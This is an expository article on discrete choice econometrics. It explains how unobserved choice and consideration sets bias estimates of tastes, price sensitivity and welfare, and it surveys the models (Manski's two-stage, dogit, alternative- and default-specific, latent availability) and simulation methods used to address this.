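# Separating tastes from available options: choice sets and consideration sets in preference estimation

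## Tastes, choice sets and the standard choice model

Discrete choice analysis is the branch of econometrics that infers people's tastes from their choices among a limited set of options, such as ways to travel to work, insurance plans or colleges. Economists use the results to forecast demand, predict how people will respond to a price and judge whether a policy has made them better off. The inference depends on what each person was choosing from, but most data sets record only what the person picked.

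A commuter drives to work on all 250 working days of a year. A travel survey may record the car, the length of the trip and the commuter's income, but not whether a bus runs near the commuter's home. The commuter may strongly prefer driving to a bus that stops outside every ten minutes, or may like buses very much but have none within five miles. The survey data would be the same in both cases. A planner considering a new bus route needs to know which is true, because the commuter might switch to the new route only in the second case.

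The problem is common. In the Census Bureau's *Transportation Options* (2025), 222.7 million American adults said they had access to a personal vehicle, but only 81.5 million said they had access to a bus. Even asking people directly may not establish who has the option. Van Exel and Rietveld (2010), in *Perceptions of public transport travel time and their effect on choice-sets*, analysed 17,642 answers from people who had driven towards Amsterdam in September 2000. Asked whether they could have made the same trip by public transport, 55% said no. The researchers could estimate the real public transport journey time for about 6,300 of the drivers, using route-planning software. For those who had said no, it averaged 68 minutes, the same as for those who regularly used public transport on that trip. But they believed it would take 109 minutes, while the regular users believed 75. Many of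 them seem to have had a usable connection without knowing how good it was.

### What people choose from

*Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two sets. The feasible set contains all the options that the researcher believes exist in the market or situation. The choice set contains the options that a particular person actually chooses from, given the limits of their awareness, attention or access. Listing the feasible options takes some judgement. For example, EPFL's lecture slides *Multinomial logit* include the horse in their list of ways to travel.

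A consideration set is a choice set limited by awareness or attention. An access constraint instead keeps an option out of reach of someone who knows of it and may want it. Usage varies across the literature. For example, *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) separates the menu a person faces from the consideration set, which is the part of the menu the person evaluates.

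The commuter may therefore have left the bus unused for any of four reasons:

- The commuter does not know that the route exists.
- The commuter knows of the route but never thinks of it when leaving for work.
- The commuter knows of the bus and would take it, but it has no wheelchair ramp or starts running after the morning shift begins.
- The commuter has compared the bus with the car and prefers the car.

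Only comparing the two gives direct evidence about the commuter's taste for buses. The reasons for not taking the bus also call for different remedies. A leaflet may help someone who has never heard of the route, and a reminder may help someone who has forgotten it. An earlier bus helps the shift worker. If the commuter has considered the bus and rejected it, the operator would have to make it cheaper, faster or more comfortable.

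In practice the boundaries are less clear. A person may ignore buses because of a settled dislike of them, so inattention partly reflects taste. A Dutch driver who rejected a journey thinking it took 109 minutes, when it really took 68, was judging a different option from the one available.

Some choice sets could have been recorded but are missing from the data. Barseghyan and colleagues give the example of a college enrolment file that omits the colleges that admitted each student. Other choice sets are known only to the person choosing, such as the computers that a shopper had heard of before buying one. In both cases, researchers most often assume, sometimes without stating it, that every person's choice set is the whole feasible set, an assumption called full consideration.

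### Random utility and the logit model

The standard model of discrete choice owes its modern form to the economist Daniel McFadden. It starts from the idea that each option gives a person some amount of utility, and that the person picks the option with the most. The researcher splits this utility into two parts:

U = V + error

V depends on things that the researcher can measure, such as travel time and cost, each multiplied by a weight. These weights are the tastes that the researcher wants to estimate. The error covers everything else that matters to the person. According to the background paper for McFadden's 2000 award on the Nobel Prize (2018) website, the person's choice is deterministic, and the randomness arises because the analyst lacks some of the information behind it. Psychologists had earlier treated choice as random in itself. The distinction makes little difference to the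 mathematics because, as McFadden (1976) explained in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, a single person who draws a new utility function for every choice is formally equivalent to a researcher's random draws from a population of people with fixed but differing utility functions.

To turn utilities into probabilities, the researcher has to assume a distribution for the errors. If they are independent across options and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, the result is the logit model:

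P(option) = exp(V of that option) ÷ sum of exp(V) over every option in the choice set

Suppose the measured utilities are 2 for the car, 1 for the bus and 0 for the bicycle, and each extra dollar of cost lowers an option's utility by 0.5. The formula then gives these probabilities.

| Option | V | exp(V) | All three available | No bus available | Bus fare up by $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2 | 7.39 | 66.5% | 88.1% | 73.6% |
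| Bus | 1 | 2.72 | 24.5% | – | 16.4% |
| Bicycle | 0 | 1.00 | 9.0% | 11.9% | 10.0% |

The car is 7.39 times as likely to be chosen as the bicycle in all three columns of probabilities. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The ratio of two options' probabilities does not depend on what else is available or how attractive the other options are, because the two probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels.

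The property is convenient but often unrealistic. In McFadden's illustration, people choose between a pony and a bicycle, and half choose each. Then a second bicycle becomes available that differs from the first only in colour and trim. One would expect half the people still to choose the pony and the rest to split between the bicycles. The logit model predicts that a third will choose each option, because it cannot represent how similar the two bicycles are. More flexible models relax the property by allowing the errors of similar options to be correlated.

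Those models fix the treatment of similar options but do not supply a missing choice set. The sum in the denominator runs over the options in each person's choice set, so the Nobel background paper lists that set among the things the analyst records, along with the person's attributes and choice. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity*, point to commuters in the San Francisco Bay Area before the BART rail system opened as an easy case, because the options were known to be the car and the bus. If a researcher wrongly includes a bus in the choice set of someone who has only a car and a bicycle, the model in the table predicts a 66.5% chance of driving when the true figure is 88.1%. The estimation then has to adjust the tastes to fit the observed choices.

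Price responses depend on the choice set in the same way. When the bus fare in the example rises by a dollar, the bus's share falls by about 8 percentage points. Roughly 7 of those points go to the car and 1 to the bicycle, in proportion to their existing shares. A commuter with no bus available does not respond to the fare. If a city has many such commuters, total ridership will change little when the fare changes, and a researcher who assumes full consideration may conclude that people there care little about money.

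### When the data cannot decide

Economists call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. Suppose 80% of a town's commuters drive, 20% take the bus, and everyone has the same measured utilities. If the bus is available to all, the logit model puts the car's utility 1.39 above that of the bus. But if only half the commuters can take the bus, 40% of that half do so, and the gap is only 0.41. Both explanations fit the 80:20 split exactly, so surveying more commuters would not show which is correct.

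Outside knowledge may narrow the range. If the planner is sure that at least half the town has a bus, the gap must lie between 0.41 and 1.39. Narrowing the gap to a range is called partial identification, while point identification would give a single number.

A shifter can supply the missing information. It is an observed variable that moves either the choice set or tastes, and the researcher assumes that it does not move the other. Suppose the town extends its bus network to every street. If everyone already had a bus, ridership should stay at 20%. If only half did, it should rise to 40%. The comparison is valid only if the extension did not change how much people like taking the bus, an assumption called an exclusion restriction. New vehicles with better seats, introduced on the same day, would violate it. A shifter can also move tastes and leave the choice set unchanged. Rain may do this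 for cycling, because it makes cycling less pleasant but does not change whether people have a bicycle.

How much a single choice reveals about tastes depends on which options were available. A person who chooses from the whole feasible set reveals a favourite, as Barseghyan and colleagues point out, while a person with only one option reveals nothing about taste. These cases are hard to tell apart, as the commuter's year of driving shows. If the car's utility exceeds that of an available bus by 8, and the errors are independent from day to day, the logit model gives about a 92% chance of 250 car trips in a row. If the car is the only option, the chance is 100% whatever the commuter's tastes. When someone chooses from several options but not the whole feasible set, the choice is informative only about the options present, so picking the car over a bicycle does not show how that person ranks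 buses.

Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, proved that this ambiguity extends well beyond the logit formula. They assume little more than that people prefer having money left over to not having it, and that choice sets stay the same when prices and incomes change. Under those conditions, for every model in which people consider only some options, there is another in which they consider all of them and make exactly the same choices. The second model compresses the utilities of the options a person considers into the range between 0 and 1, keeping their order, and gives all the excluded options utilities between −2 and −1, so the person never picks an excluded option at any price. For example, a commuter who has no bus available is represented as one who could take the bus but wouldn't at any fare.

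That last step suggests a solution, which Bhattacharya and Martin also describe. Suppose a large enough payment would make the bus the best option for almost anyone. As the payment grows, the share of people who ride then approaches the share who have the bus in their choice set. In the town above, it would approach 100% under the first account and 50% under the second. Transit agencies do not pay people that much, so researchers usually need other evidence.

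### Evidence that can separate options from tastes

The most obvious way to learn which options people considered is to ask them or watch them. Edenbrandt, Lagerkvist and colleagues, in *Seen but not considered?*, used eye-tracking to compare what people looked at with what they said they had considered. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) cautions that the options people name probably just indicate their preferences. If so, the stated lists already reflect the tastes that researchers hoped to separate from the options considered.

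Without such measurements, researchers can look for shifters, which change the options people consider but not their tastes, or for changes in the options available. For example, new hospital referral rules may change which hospitals a patient hears about without changing the patient's taste in hospitals. A new product or a product selling out changes the available options themselves. McFadden used the opening of BART, a change of this second kind, to test the standard model. He recalled in ACCESS Magazine that he set out to forecast demand for BART before the trains began running.

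Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose*, use asymmetric responses to prices to detect limited consideration. In the logit model with full consideration, a small rise in the bus fare moves as many people from the bus to the car as an equal rise in the cost of driving moves from the car to the bus. If drivers never look at bus fares, for instance, the two responses may differ. But Bhattacharya and Martin show that the symmetry can also fail when everyone considers every option, if a person's income affects which option is best, and that it can hold when people consider only a few options.

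Finally, researchers can follow the same person over time. Anything the person once chose must have been in the choice set that day. Crawford and colleagues note that if the set is stable, it contains every option the person chose before, and the independence of irrelevant alternatives allows a researcher to estimate tastes from those options alone. This works only if past choices vary, and the commuter's 250 car trips provide only one option. Alternatively, researchers can model the unseen sets explicitly, as Charles Manski proposed in 1977, by assigning a probability to each possible choice set and to each choice from it.

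## How taste estimates go wrong when every option is assumed to be considered

For a market with a single good, a few lines of arithmetic show how far assuming full consideration can distort the estimated tastes.

### A well-liked good that looks disliked

Suppose a shop sells one good for $10. Its utility is 1, and the utility of the outside option, which here means buying nothing, is 0. Only 40% of people consider the good. The other 60% have never heard of it and buy nothing. Among those who do consider it, the logit model gives the share who buy:

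L = exp(1) ÷ (exp(1) + exp(0)) = 0.731

The researcher sees only the share of the whole population who buy:

share = 0.4 × 0.731 = 0.292

Someone who assumes full consideration then works backwards from that share. With two options, the logit model puts the gap in utility at the logarithm of the ratio of their shares:

inferred utility = ln(0.292 ÷ 0.708) = −0.88

The model ranks the good below buying nothing, even though 73% of the people who consider it buy it. Improving the good would not correct this, because its share can never exceed 40%, so its inferred utility can never exceed ln(0.4 ÷ 0.6), or −0.41.

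The estimated response to price is wrong too. Suppose each extra dollar lowers the good's utility by 0.5, and the researcher watches sales as the price moves a little around $10. A small change in utility changes the true share by 0.4 × L × (1 − L) times that amount. Under full consideration, the logit model expects a change of share × (1 − share), which is 0.4L × (1 − 0.4L). The researcher's estimate has to make up the difference:

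estimated slope = true slope × (1 − L) ÷ (1 − 0.4L)

With L at 0.731, the estimated slope is −0.19 instead of −0.5, or 38% of the true value. As with the commuters who have no bus, a missing option shows up in the estimate as indifference to money. The error grows with the good's appeal, and if its utility were 3, the estimated slope would be 8% of the true value.

The model still predicts the effects of small price changes correctly, because the researcher fitted it to them, but it gets large changes wrong. If the shop cut the price by $8, the true share would rise to 39.7%, just under its ceiling, but the model predicts 65%. If an advertising campaign told everyone about the good, the share would rise to 73%, and nothing in the model would account for the increase.

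### When price affects who considers the good

So far the price has had no effect on consideration. In practice a shop may put discounted goods by the door, so that more people notice them when they are cheap. Or the makers of expensive brands may advertise more. The formula then gains a term:

estimated slope = [true slope × (1 − L) + proportional change in consideration per dollar] ÷ (1 − 0.4L)

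The true slope is −0.5 in every row below.

| Change in consideration for each extra dollar | Estimated slope |
|---|---|
| Falls by 12 percentage points | −0.61 |
| Falls by 8.8 points | −0.50 |
| No change | −0.19 |
| Rises by 5.4 points | 0 |
| Rises by 8 points | +0.09 |

In the second row two errors happen to cancel. In the last, people seem to enjoy paying more.

A simulation by Tjiong (2019), in *Impacts of survey design and model specification on willingness-to-pay estimates*, shows how ignoring limits on people's options can exaggerate their sensitivity to travel time, rather than price. Each of 540 simulated travellers made ten choices between a faster, more expensive trip and a slower, cheaper one, and all of them valued an hour at £5. Tjiong then gave them a limit of 55 minutes, which ruled out any longer trip. A logit model that ignored the limit put the value of an hour at £10.30,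 because it treated choices forced by the limit as evidence that travellers valued their time more highly. When half had a limit of 55 minutes and half 45, the estimate rose to £14.50.

Researchers often let tastes differ between people by using a mixed logit, a logit model in which the utility weights vary across the population. Tjiong found that mixed logit estimates showed almost no variation in taste when travellers had different tastes but the same 55-minute limit, and did show variation when travellers had identical tastes but different limits.

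### Why a constant for each option does not help

A common remedy is to give each option its own constant, which the model adds to that option's utility for everyone. The constants let the model match each option's overall share. In the shop example, a constant would account for the low sales at $10, but the estimated slope would still be 38% of its true value, because it depends on how sales change with price.

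For choices among several options, Crawford and colleagues derive the exact term that the standard model omits when the researcher's list includes options a person does not have. Let π be the probability that the person would pick something from their true choice set if offered the whole list. The correct model adds −ln(π) to the utility of each option the person really has, while still summing over the whole list in the denominator.

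One commuter in the earlier table has a car and a bicycle but no bus. If offered all three, this person would pick the car or the bicycle with probability π = 75.5%, so the missing term is 0.28. If the bus fare rises by a dollar, π rises to 83.6% and the term falls to 0.18, although the commuter cannot take the bus at any fare. For a neighbour who has all three options, the term is always zero, so no single constant for the car can equal the term in all three cases.

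Crawford and colleagues also measured the damage. They simulated 1,000 people making ten choices each from up to five options, with a true slope of 2. They then estimated the slope as if everyone had all five, with a constant for each option. When everyone did have all five, the estimates were almost exact. Otherwise they were often far off:

| Who lacked what | Logit slope | Mixed logit, average slope | Mixed logit, spread of slopes (truth: 0) |
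|---|---|---|---|
| 10% lacked one option | 1.78 | 1.98 | 0.50 |
| 30% lacked one option | 1.48 | 1.73 | 0.53 |
| 30% lacked three options | 0.86 | 1.53 | 0.92 |
| 10% lacked their favourite, which was far better than the next best | 1.26 | 2.01 | 0.89 |

In the first three rows, options were missing at random, so the bias can arise even when people's tastes are unrelated to which options they lack. The mixed logit recovered the average slope more accurately, but only by estimating differences in taste that did not exist.

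More elaborate fixes have the same weakness. *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose* discusses adding separate constants for products on different shelves and letting price effects differ by product. Both keep the symmetry between price responses that limited consideration tends to break, so the model can still be wrong.

### Evidence on forecasts and welfare

Transport researchers encountered this problem early when studying captive travellers, who have only one option. The 60% who have never heard of the good in the shop are also captive. Swait and Ben Akiva, in *Analysis of the effects of captivity on travel time and cost elasticities*, concluded from theory and data that ignoring captivity can significantly bias estimated tastes and forecasts, and so lead agencies to spend money in the wrong places.

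Ortuzar (1980), in *Multimodal Choice Modelling*, advised removing captive travellers, such as people who need a car during the working day, from the sample. These travellers are hard to identify. Ortuzar also argued that data from a single point in time cannot separate differences in taste from constraints or habit.

Williams and Ortuzar (1982), in *Behavioural theories of dispersion and the mis-specification of travel demand models*, used simulation to study what happens when a forecaster is wrong about how people decide. Their cases included travellers with limited information and travellers who followed habit. They warned against judging a model only by how well it fits the data. Tjiong's results support this warning. As the unseen time limit tightened to 55 minutes, a standard measure of fit rose from 0.21 to 0.45 while the estimated value of time doubled. The fit improved even as the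 estimates got worse because travellers with only one option are easy to predict.

Errors in estimated tastes carry over into welfare measures, which put a money value on what people gain or lose. Li, Adamowicz and Swait (2015), in *The effect of choice set misspecification on welfare measures*, simulated people who rule out any option that fails a cutoff, as someone might refuse to consider a lake more than two hours' drive away. Standard models that ignored or misdescribed this step underestimated welfare measures by 30–50%.

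The error can also go the other way. In the shop example, the good is worth an average of $1.05 per person across the population, counting people who never consider it as gaining nothing. The full-consideration model gives an estimate of $1.82, because its shallow slope implies that many buyers would pay far more than $10. A researcher therefore cannot correct a welfare estimate by scaling it up.

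Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of leaving out options that people do have. A survey might offer two hypothetical holidays and the answer "neither". Someone who picks "neither" may dislike travel, or may have a better holiday in mind. In *Test of Choice Set Misspecification for Discrete Models of Consumer Choice*, DeShazo, Cameron and Saenz devised a test for such omitted substitutes. The test requires a list of the real alternatives, but doesn't require knowing which one each person would choose. In the published version, *The effect of consumers' real-world choice sets on inferences*, they compared rival models on survey data and concluded that overlooking the substitutes can noticeably bias welfare estimates.

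Leaving options out can be harmless in a plain logit model because of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In *The Choice Set Matters*, Campbell (2026) tested how far this extends by removing luxury cars from data on American car sales from 1971 to 1990 and counting their buyers as having bought nothing. When the plain logit model was exactly right and had a constant for each year, the estimated price responses for the other cars barely changed. When the model allowed tastes to vary across buyers, these estimates often changed by 20–30%, even if the model was otherwise correct.

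In a second simulation, based on breakfast cereals, Campbell made richer shoppers less sensitive to price, with an interaction between income and price of +13.96. Campbell then added a specialty store that opened only in high-income markets. A researcher who did not know about the store would estimate the interaction at −2.36 and wrongly conclude that richer shoppers were more sensitive to price.

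Most of these figures come from simulations because measuring the error requires knowing the true tastes. With market data, researchers can usually only check how much their estimates depend on the assumption. Crawford and colleagues did this for chocolate bar purchases and found that the assumed choice sets materially changed the estimated sensitivity to price and advertising. *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose* also found that conventional models misstated price responses in a laboratory test where the experimenters knew the choice sets.

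### When the assumption does little harm

Ortuzar expected little trouble in studies of travel mode, because there are few modes. Capurso (2019) objects that people may not consider every mode even when there are few. The shop example supports Capurso, since the shop has only one good and the estimates are still badly wrong. Even if 95% of people considered that good, the estimated slope would be 12% too small.

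Whether the people who lack an option would have chosen it matters more. If they would almost never have chosen it, π is close to 1 and the missing term is close to zero. For example, including horses among the ways to commute barely affects the estimates if hardly anyone would ride one.

A constant can also work for a good that few people want, as long as consideration does not change with price. If the good in the shop had a utility of −4, under 2% of those who considered it would buy it. The estimated slope would then be 99% of the true slope, and a constant would absorb the error in the level.

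### Warning signs in the data

Some patterns should make a researcher doubt full consideration, though each has other possible causes.

Some people pick a dominated option, one that is worse than another on every measured feature. They may never have seen the better one. But Ortuzar cautioned that an option can look dominated just because the researcher has not measured what makes it attractive.

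Assuming that people consider every option can produce implausibly high estimates of switching costs. *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose* reports that over 90% of members of Medicare Part D, the US prescription drug insurance programme, keep their existing plan. A model that assumes full consideration has to attribute this to a cost of switching. Suppose 90% of people keep their plan when an identical one is available, and each $100 of premium lowers utility by 0.2. The logit model then implies a switching cost of about $1,100. If that seems too high for doing the paperwork and learning a new list of covered drugs, many members probably never looked at other plans.

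An option that seems to become more attractive whenever it has more room was probably unavailable to some people before. A full dialysis clinic, for example, cannot take new patients, however many would like to go there. In the shop example, raising availability from 40% to 60% would raise the good's inferred utility from −0.88 to −0.25, although neither the good nor anyone's taste had changed. Crowding can produce a similar pattern if people dislike a busy clinic.

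In standard discrete choice models, adding an option can never make an existing one more popular. Chicu and Masten (2013) built a test of this rule in *A specification test for discrete choice models*, applied it to the 1896 US House election, and rejected commonly used models of voting. The rule might fail because a new option draws attention to others like it, or because it changes how people judge them. Passing the test is only weak evidence that people consider every option, because the rule also holds if people notice each option independently of the rest, however few they notice.

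## Modelling which options enter the choice set

Manski's 1977 proposal is a two-stage model. A person first gets a choice set C, with probability P(C), and then picks an option j from it:

P(j) = sum of P(C) × P(j given C), over every choice set C that contains j

The second stage is often the ordinary logit model. The first stage is harder to specify, because there are so many possible sets.

Take the car, bus and bicycle from the earlier examples, with utilities of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose everyone can use a bicycle, 80% can use a car and 50% can use a bus, and access to a car is independent of access to a bus. There are then four choice sets.

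| Choice set | Share of people | Car | Bus | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle only | 10% | – | – | 100% |
| Bus and bicycle | 10% | – | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| Car and bicycle | 40% | 88.1% | – | 11.9% |
| All three | 40% | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Everyone | 100% | 61.8% | 17.1% | 21.1% |

More people cycle than take the bus, although the bus has the higher utility. A logit model that assumed full consideration would estimate the bicycle's utility as 0.21 above that of the bus, when it is 1 below.

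If the bicycle could be missing too, there would be seven possible sets. In general, J options form 2^J − 1 non-empty sets, so ten options form 1,023 and twenty form 1,048,575.

Limited data become a problem long before limited computing power does. Ten options can form 1,023 non-empty sets, which have 1,022 free probabilities, but the options' market shares provide only nine independent numbers. Observing how shares change with prices adds information, but the set probabilities may change with prices too. As *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose* notes, if these probabilities can vary in any way, choices alone cannot determine them. Researchers therefore have to restrict the first stage of the model, which describes how choice sets form.

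### Letting each option enter separately

In the alternative-specific model, each option enters the choice set independently, with its own consideration probability, as in the table above. With ten options, the model has at most ten such probabilities, and the researcher usually lets each depend on the option's features, such as price.

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose half of a town's adults have no driving licence, and the other half can use both their own car and a car-sharing service. Each option is open to 50% of people, so the model would put a quarter of the town in each of four groups (both options, neither, only the car, only car-sharing), although nobody has just one option. Bierlaire, Hurtubia and Flötteröd (2009), in *An analysis of the implicit choice set generation*, also object that people may rule out several options for related reasons. However, *What do Consumers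 Consider Before they Choose* cites some evidence for independence, a laboratory experiment in which Aguiar and colleagues observed choices from every possible subset of the products and found patterns consistent with independent consideration.

When options enter the choice set independently, a person can also end up with none. If only half the people in the example had a bicycle, the model would give 20% × 50% × 50% = 5% of people nothing to choose from, but everyone in a travel survey made a trip. The usual correction rules out the empty set and divides the probability of every other set by 0.95. An option's consideration probability is then no longer the share of people who have that option. The car's is still 80%, but 84.2% of people in the corrected model have a car.

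Alternatively, the researcher can assume that every choice set includes a particular option. Agarwal and Somaini (2025), in *Demand Analysis under Latent Choice Constraints*, do this with the outside option, which can represent everything outside the market.

The consideration probabilities themselves need an explanation, and Swait and Ben-Akiva (1987), in *Incorporating random constraints in discrete models of choice set generation*, proposed one. People rule out options that break some constraint, but the researcher does not know exactly where each person's limit lies. Someone may ignore the train if the station is a long walk away, for example, and as Bierlaire and colleagues ask, how long is a long walk? A common answer is a smooth curve:

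consideration probability = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(steepness × (distance − typical limit)))

With a typical limit of 1 km and a steepness of 4, 88% of people would consider a station 0.5 km away, 50% one at 1 km and 12% one at 1.5 km. The researcher estimates both the limit and the steepness from the choices. With several independent constraints, an option has to pass all of them, so the researcher multiplies the probabilities of passing each one. Ben-Akiva and Bierlaire, in *Discrete Choice Methods and Their Applications to Short Term Travel Decisions*, give the example of drivers who on average reject any route more than twice as long as the shortest one.

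### All-or-nothing attention

The default-specific model allows only two choice sets. A person either keeps the default without looking or compares all the options. If μ is the probability of looking, then:

P(default) = (1 − μ) + μ × P(default given all options)

P(other option) = μ × P(other option given all options)

Limited consideration can explain why 90% of insurance members keep their plan, without the $1,100 switching cost that a model with full consideration required. Suppose 80% of members never look at other plans, and the other 20% look and find a second plan identical to their own. Half of those who look will stay with their own plan, so the share who keep it is 80% + 10% = 90%.

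Researchers usually let μ depend on the features of the default. A large increase in the default's premium may prompt people to look at other plans, while a price cut by a plan they have never looked at does not. This fits a simple account of attention: searching takes effort, so people search only once the default has become bad enough.

But someone who starts looking at insurance may face dozens of plans and is unlikely to compare them all. *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose* therefore combines the two models. In this hybrid, a person either looks or doesn't, and if they look, each plan enters their choice set with its own probability. The default is always in the set. If every plan's probability is 1, the hybrid becomes the default-specific model, and if everyone looks, it becomes the alternative-specific one.

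The hybrid model can also explain why 90% of members keep their plan. Suppose 40% of members look, but only half of them notice the second plan. Then 20% of members compare the two plans and 10% switch, as before.

All three models assume that the unobserved reasons for noticing an option are unrelated to the unobserved reasons for liking it. This assumption fails if people who love cycling are more likely to read about new bicycles. Researchers can relax it, but they need additional shifters to do so. The models also rule out unobserved events that draw attention to several options at once, and they limit how one option's features can affect attention to its rivals.

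### Captive travellers and the dogit

Transport researchers had an earlier way to simplify the first stage. In *The dogit model* (1979), Gaudry and Dagenais allowed some people to be captive to a single option while everyone else chose freely from the full set. With ten options, the model needs only 11 choice sets, the ten single options and the full set. Bellemare (2018), in *'Metrics Monday*, explains that the name is pronounced "dodge it" because the model lets researchers avoid deciding whether to impose the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

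Each option has a captivity weight of zero or more. The share of people captive to an option is its weight divided by 1 plus the sum of all the weights, and the free make up the rest. Suppose the car has a weight of 0.5 and the bus 0.25:

- captive to the car: 0.5 ÷ 1.75 = 28.6%
- captive to the bus: 0.25 ÷ 1.75 = 14.3%
- free to choose: 1 ÷ 1.75 = 57.1%

If 60% of the people who are free to choose take the car, its total share is 28.6% + 0.6 × 57.1% = 62.9%. The car's share stays between 28.6% and 85.7%, however good or bad the bus becomes.

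If all the weights are zero, the dogit becomes the logit model. If only some are zero, two options without captives keep a constant ratio of shares when a third option changes, as in the logit. The ratio between an option with captives and one without changes. The default-specific model is a dogit in which only the default has captives. In the insurance example, the 80% who never look correspond to a captivity weight of 4 for the default.

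Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A Multi-Modal Network Equilibrium Model with Captive Mode Choice*, cite studies that found over 48% of American intercity passengers were captive to the car and about 70% of American transit riders were captive to public transport. In their simulations of decisions about adding bus lanes, allowing for captives had up to a 50% chance of changing the decision in some settings.

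But a captivity weight does not prove that anyone lacks a choice. Suppose no one in the example is captive to the car, but for 28.6% of people the car's utility is 5 higher than the bus's. The logit model predicts that 99.3% of this group will drive. If the bus's utility rises by 1, 98.2% still will. A researcher who saw only changes of that size would classify almost the whole group as captive. But if the bus's utility rose by 5, half of the group would take the bus, and a forecast based on captivity would miss that shift.

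Bordley (1990), in *The dogit model is applicable even without perfectly captive buyers*, derives the dogit from a marketing model of brand loyalty in which buyers need not be perfectly captive. Gaudry and Dagenais had offered two readings of their dogit parameters, as captive markets or as a compulsive element in people's behaviour. Habit makes it even harder to separate tastes from the options a person considers. Vij, in *Incorporating the Influence of Latent Model Preferences in Travel Demand Models*, describes "modality styles", lifestyles that may shape both which ways of travelling a person would consider and how much the person cares about speed or cost.

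Tying captivity to observed constraints can make it more credible. Swait and Ben-Akiva did this in a companion paper, *Empirical test of a constrained choice discrete model* (1987), with a model that generalises the dogit. They fitted it to journeys to work from a 1977 survey in São Paulo, and compared it with a logit model on fit and on the predicted responses to changes in travel time, cost and income. They found it more flexible than the dogit, both in theory and on the São Paulo data. Some ambiguity remains, because a variable such as income can affect both whether people have a car and how much they mind paying for one.

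### Using survey answers without taking them literally

A survey can ask people which options they had, but their answers may be wrong. Many of the Dutch drivers who said they could not have used public transport seem to have been wrong. Moshe Ben-Akiva and Bruno Boccara's *Discrete choice models with latent choice sets* (1995) treats availability as a hidden variable and the survey answers as evidence about it.

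Suppose half of a town has a usable bus, and 30% of those people say they don't. Everyone without a bus correctly says so. Then 65% of the town reports having no bus, but 23% of them have one. A researcher who took the answers literally would put availability at 35% instead of 50%. A latent availability model estimates how often people misreport, along with their tastes. Observed choices help with this, since anyone who reports having no bus but rides one must have had it available.

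### Putting availability inside utility

The number of sets led other researchers to look for a shortcut that avoids sets altogether. In a logit model, removing an option is the same as adding the logarithm of 0, or minus infinity, to its utility. Adding the logarithm of 1 changes nothing. Cascetta and Papola, and later Martínez and colleagues, proposed using the values in between, so that an option with a consideration probability of 0.5 loses 0.69 of utility. The model then needs only one term per option:

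P(j) = φ(j) × exp(V(j)) ÷ sum of φ(k) × exp(V(k)) over all options

Here φ is the consideration probability. Bierlaire and colleagues showed that the formula can be badly wrong. They examined a case with two options, one that everyone has and another that people have with some probability. The table gives the results of their formulas when that probability is 50%.

| Utility of the uncertain option, relative to the other | Share choosing the option everyone has, two-stage model | Same share, soft penalty |
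|---|---|---|
| −2 | 94.0% | 93.7% |
| 0 | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| +2 | 56.0% | 21.3% |
| +4 | 50.9% | 3.5% |

Half of the people have only one option, so its share can never fall below 50%. The soft penalty allows a lower share because a sufficiently attractive alternative can make up for losing 0.69 of utility, whereas people without a station cannot take the train, however attractive it is.

Bierlaire and colleagues then tested the shortcut on simulated choices. They took the travel times and costs from 5,607 observations in a survey about a proposed Swiss high-speed train, and generated choices from a model with known taste parameters. Every simulated traveller considered both kinds of train, but the probability of considering the car fell with driving time, reaching 50% at three hours. They ran the simulation 100 times for each of five settings of how steeply this probability fell.

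The two-stage model recovered the true values every time, apart from sampling error. With the most gradual cutoff, the soft penalty underestimated the effect of travel time by about 30% and the effect of cost by about 20%. The errors shrank as the cutoff became sharper, because most consideration probabilities were then close to 0 or 1, where the two models agree. Bierlaire and colleagues concluded that the soft penalty is a separate model, which describes people who dislike going past a limit but will do so for a good enough option. They advised against using it to represent choice sets.

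Swait (2001), in *Choice set generation within the generalized extreme value family*, keeps the sets but makes their probabilities depend on preferences. The more utility a person can expect from a set, the more likely the person is to have it. In the simplest case, a set's probability is proportional to the sum of exp(V) over its options. For the car, bus and bicycle, only 25% of people then consider all three. But this sum cancels the denominator of the second-stage logit formula, so the final choice probabilities are exactly those of a logit model in which everyone considers everything. In this case, no amount of choice data could show whether consideration sets really exist, a question that Shocker, Ben-Akiva and colleagues discuss in *Consideration Set Influences on Consumer Decision-Making and Choice*. Swait's general model avoids the cancellation by letting utility affect the two stages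 with different strengths.

### Computing with too many sets

With a handful of options, a computer can add up every term in Manski's formula. With twenty, it would have to evaluate more than a million possible choice sets for each person, and repeat the work every time the estimation tries new parameter values. With fifty, there are more than a thousand trillion sets.

Simulation replaces the full sum over possible sets with an average over a random sample of them. In the alternative-specific model, each draw randomly includes or excludes each option according to its consideration probability, then applies the logit formula to the options included. The average over 1,000 draws has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, however many possible sets there are. A small change in a consideration probability either adds or removes an option in a given draw or leaves the set unchanged,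 so the simulated fit changes in jumps. Many estimation routines work only if it changes smoothly, so researchers can keep the same simulated sets and reweight them as the probabilities change.

Agarwal and Somaini, who study admissions to dialysis clinics, use a Gibbs sampler, which alternates between drawing choice sets and drawing utilities. Suppose a commuter took the bus. The sampler starts from a guess at this person's utilities and then repeats three steps:

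1. It draws a choice set that fits the utilities. The bus must be in the set. If the car currently has a higher utility than the bus, the car must be out, or the commuter would have driven. If the bicycle has a lower utility, it may be in or out, and the sampler decides at random using its consideration probability.
2. It draws new utilities that fit the set. The bus must now beat everything in the set, but options outside it can have any utility.
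3. It updates the taste weights and consideration probabilities, treating the drawn sets and utilities as if they were data.

With twenty options, each round takes about twenty in-or-out draws per person instead of a sum over a million sets. After many rounds, the average of the parameter draws is the estimate. In large samples this is equivalent to maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the parameters that make the observed choices most probable. Sampling does not add evidence, so if two combinations of tastes and choice sets fit equally well, the sampler may drift between them or settle on whichever one the researcher's starting assumptions favour.

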